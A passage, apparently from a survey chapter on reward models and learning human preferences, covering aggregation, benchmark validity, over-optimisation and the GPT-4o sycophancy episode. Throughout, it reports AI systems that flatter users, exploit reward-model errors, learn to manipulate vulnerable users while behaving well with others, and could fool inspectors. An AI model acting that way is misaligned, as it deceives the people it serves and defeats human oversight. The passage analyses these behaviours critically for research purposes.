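The claim that B is better on average in the 80/20 example depends on an assumption that the comparisons can't support, even with unlimited answers from every person. Comparisons can't distinguish a strong preference from careful choosing, so the minority might prefer B by only 1, as much as the majority prefers A, but choose carefully, with β = 10. A would then be better on average by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Gölz and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming the same β for everyone.

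Ratings might avoid this problem, because fitting a model to them by least squares recovers the average rating. But people may use the scale differently, and Kirk and colleagues accept that PRISM's ratings are less comparable between people than rankings would be. A developer could rescale each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1. That gives everyone an equal say, but it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. A student who can't afford college without a grant has more at stake than a classmate who finds the information a nuisance. The developer knows this from facts about money and college that aren't in the ratings.

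When each user can get a different answer, personalised models avoid the need to compare different people's preferences. They don't help when one user's answer affects other people, such as when someone asks for help harassing a neighbour. In those cases, someone has to decide whose preferences count and whether annotators have the authority to speak for the public.

### Echoing the user

A model that learns what one person rewards may learn to agree with them. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had an AI system score the conversations on ten-point scales. The fine-tuned models scored 0.5 points higher than the others for sycophancy and 0.6 higher for acting like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings for both, even after the researchers controlled for length. An extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher, though the increase for an extra point of specific,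 tailored content was more than twice as large.

These figures show that pooling doesn't prevent sycophancy. They don't show that personalisation makes it worse, because they combine the personal and pooled models. The objection to personal models is still reasonable, because people differ more in their opinions than in how much they like being agreed with. A pooled model can flatter everyone, but it can't side with both parties to a dispute unless they reveal their views in the conversation. A personal model could side with each of them from the first message. Developers could reduce this risk by personalising length and tone but not factual claims, which would require people to judge each of these separately.

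### Misreporting to sway the result

When many people's answers determine one outcome, some of them can gain by lying. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count is known to have this property, so pooled reward models have it too.

In the example with three answers, B won with a Borda count of 70% to A's 60%. The people who prefer A could make A win, without lying about A, by falsely claiming that C is better than B. If just over a third of them did so, B would win fewer than 80% of its comparisons with C, and its Borda count would fall below 60%. Tests for inconsistency within one annotator would not catch them, because they could give the same false answer every time.

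To sway the result by misreporting their preferences, annotators would need to know which answers were close rivals and see the right pairs. A paid annotator judging random pairs has little chance of doing this and little reason to try. An organised group rating a widely used chatbot's answers to a political question has a better chance and more reason. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not test whether annotators misreport in this way, but Treiman and colleagues found that people respond differently to unfair offers when they know they are training an AI system. Personal reward models weaken the incentive to misreport, since users who do so mostly worsen the answers they receive themselves.

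## Testing a learned model and acting on it

Before a system acts on a model of what people want, its developers need to know how good the model is. The table lists five tests from weakest to strongest, using the example of the woman who chooses between the café and the doughnut shop.

| Test | Applied to the woman's lunches | What a model can pass and still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction | Predict lunches left out of the training data | Whether she wanted the doughnuts or gave in to temptation |
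| Prediction in new situations | Predict her lunch after the doughnut shop moves | The same, if both explanations predict the same choice |
| Recovery of assigned preferences | Tell volunteers what each lunch is worth to them, then infer the values from their choices | What people want when nobody has told them |
| Response to changed beliefs | Tell her the café is open, and check that the model revises her beliefs and not her rewards | Mistakes that don't come from false beliefs |
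| Judgement of the resulting system | Let a system order her lunches for a month, then ask her and a dietitian about the results | Errors that both of them still make |

Even a perfect model can't predict every held-out choice, because people are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They picked the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called one much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If we ignore ties and assume that a person picks their usual favourite with probability p each time, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.739 for the strong preferences. This makes p about 0.85, so even a perfect model would predict only 85% of them. The limit for slight preferences is about 71%, so a reward model that scores 70% on them may already be close to the best possible accuracy.

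Accuracy in new situations matters more for reward models than for most predictors, because training moves a system towards answers that nobody has compared. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed collection of answers, whereas RLHF applies the reward model only to answers from the system being trained. Weaknesses can also appear when the labels come from a different source. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used simulated labels. With labels from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted preferences well, and choosing questions to be informative worked no better than choosing them at random.

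In the recovery test, researchers know the right answer because they supplied it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for example, told participants what earned points in the delivery task. But people don't always adopt the preferences they are given. In a study for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips from a simulated task, with each clip's true return shown above it. When the clip with the higher return looked clumsy, most of them preferred the other one. A reward model that fitted their answers perfectly would not have recovered the assigned rewards.

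A reward model that leaves out beliefs always fails the fourth test. If the woman switches to the café after learning that it is open, the model can only represent the switch as an increase in how much she likes the café.

The last test comes closest to measuring what developers care about, but it is slow and expensive. Judges with more time or knowledge can catch what annotators missed. However, they may apply different standards, as the three psychiatrists did, and a persuasive system may mislead them too. The test also requires a finished system, so developers look for a cheaper one that predicts its result.

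### Do benchmark scores predict the result?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model has to score one good answer above three worse ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on its widely used predecessor.

The researchers then compared the benchmark scores with results from two ways of using a reward model. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Across 113 reward models, with N = 16, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

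The benchmark scores were much less informative about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model, which averaged 54.1 on a set of tasks beforehand. The worst reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the language model to roughly 60. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because the researchers had built them from a different base model than the one being trained. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

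In a more worrying example, Lai, Huang and colleagues (*R-Align*, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. The two scored 74.1% and 74.7% on one benchmark and were within a point of each other on two more. The researchers trained the same language model with each. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model's performance kept improving in one and collapsed in the other.

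They traced the difference to the reward models' reasons for their choices. In their illustration, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and one answer consoles the user while the other lectures about anxiety. The reward model correctly picks the consoling answer, but its reason is that the answer contains a bulleted list. A system trained on many such judgments will learn to write lists. On one benchmark, the reward model behind the collapse gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other. Across the reward models tested, the quality of the trained system had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with ordinary accuracy, but 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of choices that were right for the right reasons.

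These high correlations come from only a handful of reward models and need to be replicated, especially since another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them. The training result is more direct evidence. Rewarding a reward model for sound reasons as well as correct choices raised the final system's average score from 59.4 to 61.7.

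Benchmarks of personal preferences are even worse at predicting downstream performance. Reward models' rankings on *Personalized RewardBench* had a rank correlation of 0.26 with their rankings in best-of-N sampling and 0.37 with their rankings in reinforcement learning. Two alternative benchmarks did worse.

### Why searching for high scores finds the errors

A benchmark measures how often a reward model is right. The answers that the model overrates most can be so rare that they barely affect its accuracy, but a system that searches for the highest score selects for them.

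Suppose the true values of a language model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A reward model scores them all correctly except for one answer in 1,000, which has a flaw that makes it worth −5 but gets a score of 10. This reward model ranks about 99.8% of random pairs correctly. The table gives the average result when a system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

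| Answers written | Chance of keeping a flawed one | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −2.0 |

Up to about 100 answers, searching harder helps. After that the score goes on rising while the true value collapses.

Ordinary noise doesn't cause such a collapse. If the score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, and both have a mean of 0, then

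E[true value | score] = score × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, an answer that scores 4 is on average worth only 2, but a higher score still predicts a better answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this result to argue that simple noise cannot explain the falls they observed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an error that adds the same amount to every score does no harm, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that the search finds.

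### How far a system can safely optimise

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this effect, which they call over-optimisation. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

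They measured how far the system had moved by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gold reward followed two curves:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly it shrinks. For best-of-n sampling, the reward peaks at d = α/2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,400 answers. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

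Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold reward the system could reach, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. The usual penalty for drifting from the original policy stopped the system earlier on the same curve, but did not improve the gold reward at a given distance from that policy. Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that skip the separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation, have the same problem and fit the reinforcement learning curve too.

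Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If the true values of answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they prove that the gain over the original policy is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data reveal nothing about any others, so the system can do no better than pick the best relevant one among those. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 log n) above the average.

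With p = 1, the limit is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%. The formula implies that the drift developers allow a system should grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth over this range of M, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with up to 4 billion. The square root of log M explained 95–99% of the variation in the peak gold reward. For the smallest reward models, log M fitted about equally well, so the experiment supports slow growth in the gains more strongly than it supports the exact formula. The gold model again stood in for people, and the researchers selected among existing answers instead of training a system.

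The proof assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the answers' values. Developers might therefore do better by collecting new comparisons of the system's latest answers and retraining the reward model on them. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

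In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small shift in the signals' weights can change which answer training favours. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than an honest one, and the thumbs signal scores it 2 points higher. Training favours the honest answer if the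 thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, and the flattering one if it has 40%.

The update generally scored well on OpenAI's evaluation datasets, although none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each model before release, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

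The release was complete by Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to collect thumbs-up was likely to do well whether or not its answers were good for people. The experts' unease was better evidence because training had not optimised for their approval. Still, a single case doesn't show how often such vague concerns are right. OpenAI has since said that it will let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy.

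Averages over users can also hide harm to a few. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

### When acting changes what people want

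OpenAI first explained GPT-4o's sycophancy by saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Training a system to maximise people's satisfaction over months or years would not be a simple fix, because the system could then raise its future ratings by changing the people who give them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single reward function with a family of them, R_θ, where θ stands for everything about a person's state of mind that affects their judgement. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

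In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates this at −100 at first, but seeing the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates it at +100. Suppose leaving him alone earns 0. Showing him the theories every day for ten days earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so a system that maximises the sum of his ratings will convert him. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have this kind of objective.

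A developer could instead judge everything by Bob's initial reward function. This protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he already believes in them, the system will keep supplying them and prevent him from changing his mind. Similarly, a therapy chatbot optimised for what a client wanted on the first day might encourage unhealthy habits of thought that the client would otherwise have questioned.

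Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and all have flaws. Some allow influence that people would object to, while others are so cautious that the system may do nothing in many situations. Rewards alone aren't enough to distinguish manipulation from help. Someone who hates the first week of an exercise programme and is glad of it afterwards could have the same rewards as Bob. Deciding which influence is legitimate therefore requires a judgement that no amount of preference data can provide. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people usually help one another acceptably without having settled the question.

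AI systems can change people's choices within one conversation. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial in which 233 people rated four options in hypothetical situations before and after talking to an AI assistant. One option was the best for them and three were harmful. The first group had a neutral assistant, the second had an assistant with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and the third had an assistant with the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

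In emotional situations, such as a conflict with someone, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative assistant, 41.5% with the one that also had a list of tactics, and 12.8% with the neutral one. In purchasing decisions, both manipulative assistants had rates of about 60%. The neutral assistant's rate was much lower, though the paper gives it as 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results. The list of tactics made no clear difference, so a hidden aim was enough to raise the rates.

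The researchers told the assistants to manipulate people, and participants had nothing real at stake. The trial therefore shows what such systems can do, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary assistants manipulate people. The most useful result for developers may be that between 76% and 87% of participants found the manipulative assistants helpful, so helpfulness ratings would not have caught the manipulation.

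### People who believe a machine has predicted them

A system can change behaviour without giving advice. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this on 1,305 people in four studies based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory.

In the basic version, box A contains $1 and box B contains either $3 or nothing. Participants take either both boxes or only box B. Before they choose, they are told that an AI system has predicted their choice, and that box B contains $3 only if the system predicted they would take box B alone. In fact, no AI system made a prediction. The contents are already fixed when participants choose, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only box B.

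In the first study, 41% of people took only box B when a prediction had supposedly determined the contents, compared with 26% when a random wheel supposedly had. In the second, the figures were 45% and 15.3% for people who did not interact with the system first. Across both studies, the supposed prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the certain dollar by 3.39.

This tests the response to changed beliefs, because the pay-offs were the same in both groups. If a developer leaves out beliefs when fitting the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 to the second study, the extra dollar appears to be worth log(0.847/0.153) = 1.71 to the random group and log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 to the AI group. There is no reason to think the groups valued money so differently.

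Adding a belief about the system's accuracy would only partly fix the model. If someone treats their own choice as evidence of what the system predicted, and thinks the system is right with probability q, taking only box B is worth 3q on average and taking both is worth 1 + 3(1 − q). Taking only box B is therefore better only if q is above two-thirds. People's average estimate of q was about 62%, and those who took one box gave similar estimates to those who took both. So the two groups apparently differed in how they reasoned, which is part of the decision procedure.

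The effect also occurs when the predictor is human. In everyday scenarios such as a job interview, 26.7% of choices followed the one-box pattern when an AI system had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when there was no prediction.

In the last study, people played five rounds and saw the prediction after each. The system learned nothing and always predicted the same choice for a given person, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. People who kept seeing predictions that they would take both boxes increasingly did so. Because people were changing to fit the predictions, a developer who measured only accuracy would have wrongly thought that the model was improving. Held-out prediction is therefore a safer test when people don't see the predictions, or don't know about them.

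### Whether systems should model people at all

Gorman and Armstrong (2022) conclude in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that accurate models of people are themselves a danger. They simulated a system that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Users are more likely to finish a video if it matches their preferences or if its tricks, such as cliffhangers, match their weaknesses. But they benefit only from a match with their preferences, and a video that matches those preferences poorly leaves them worse off than doing something else.

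A system with complete information about its users, designed to get them to watch, did so about 77% of the time but left them an average of 2.4 points worse off per day. One that always picked the video they would like best got them to watch only 46% of the time but left them about 3 points better off. Among the systems designed to maximise watching, the one that started with information about preferences alone did the least harm, but this didn't last because it learned people's weaknesses from what they watched.

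Gorman and Armstrong conclude that giving a system information about people's irrationalities is more dangerous than giving it information about their values. Their simulation largely assumes this, since weaknesses in it can only be exploited. The simulation is better evidence that a system's objective matters. The system with full information and the one that picked users' favourite videos both had perfect information about users' preferences. The first left users worse off and the second left them better off, because only the second used that information for their benefit. The proposal to teach systems people's values directly, without their biases, also faces Christiano's problem that anything people say about their values may itself contain mistakes.

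Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, worry that testing an AI system is less reliable when the system models people. They imagine an advanced system that designs a city's transport network, which people inspect before building it. If the system has no model of people, a design that looks good to the inspectors probably is good, but a system with such a model may have found a design that appeals to them instead of one that serves the city. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

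Suppose 10% of a system's designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 67% chance of being good. If a model of the inspectors raises the approval rate for bad designs to 50%, that chance falls to 17%. But knowing about people should also lead to better designs. If it raises the share of good designs to 60%, an approved design has a 73% chance of being good, even if inspectors approve half of the bad ones. The disagreement is partly about which effect would be larger, which probably depends on whether the system is optimising for the network or for approval.

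They also worry about programming errors. A system that optimises the wrong thing is more dangerous if its mistaken goal is closely connected to human preferences. The extreme case is a reversed sign, which makes the system pursue the opposite of what people prefer. They also consider modelling people to be very close to manipulating them, because both use the same knowledge.

Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard these arguments as decisive, and they also give the main counterarguments. It is hard to specify a useful task completely without referring to what people want, and written specifications usually leave out something that matters. Even the designer of a transport network needs to know how people travel. Avoiding human models is most realistic for tasks such as proving theorems, where results can be checked without relying on anyone's approval.

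For general assistants, the case for modelling people is stronger. An assistant that can't tell a user's settled wish from a passing temptation, or a false belief from a preference, will make the mistakes described in earlier sections. Keeping the assistant ignorant of people isn't a realistic safeguard either, because a language model learns a great deal about them from its training text. Developers have more control over what they reward and how they test, and they can keep some judgements, such as those of expert testers, out of the reward. This protection weakens with use, because if developers revise a system each time it fails an inspection, they gradually select for systems that pass, including any that pass by fooling the inspectors. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than the pressure from training directly on approval.
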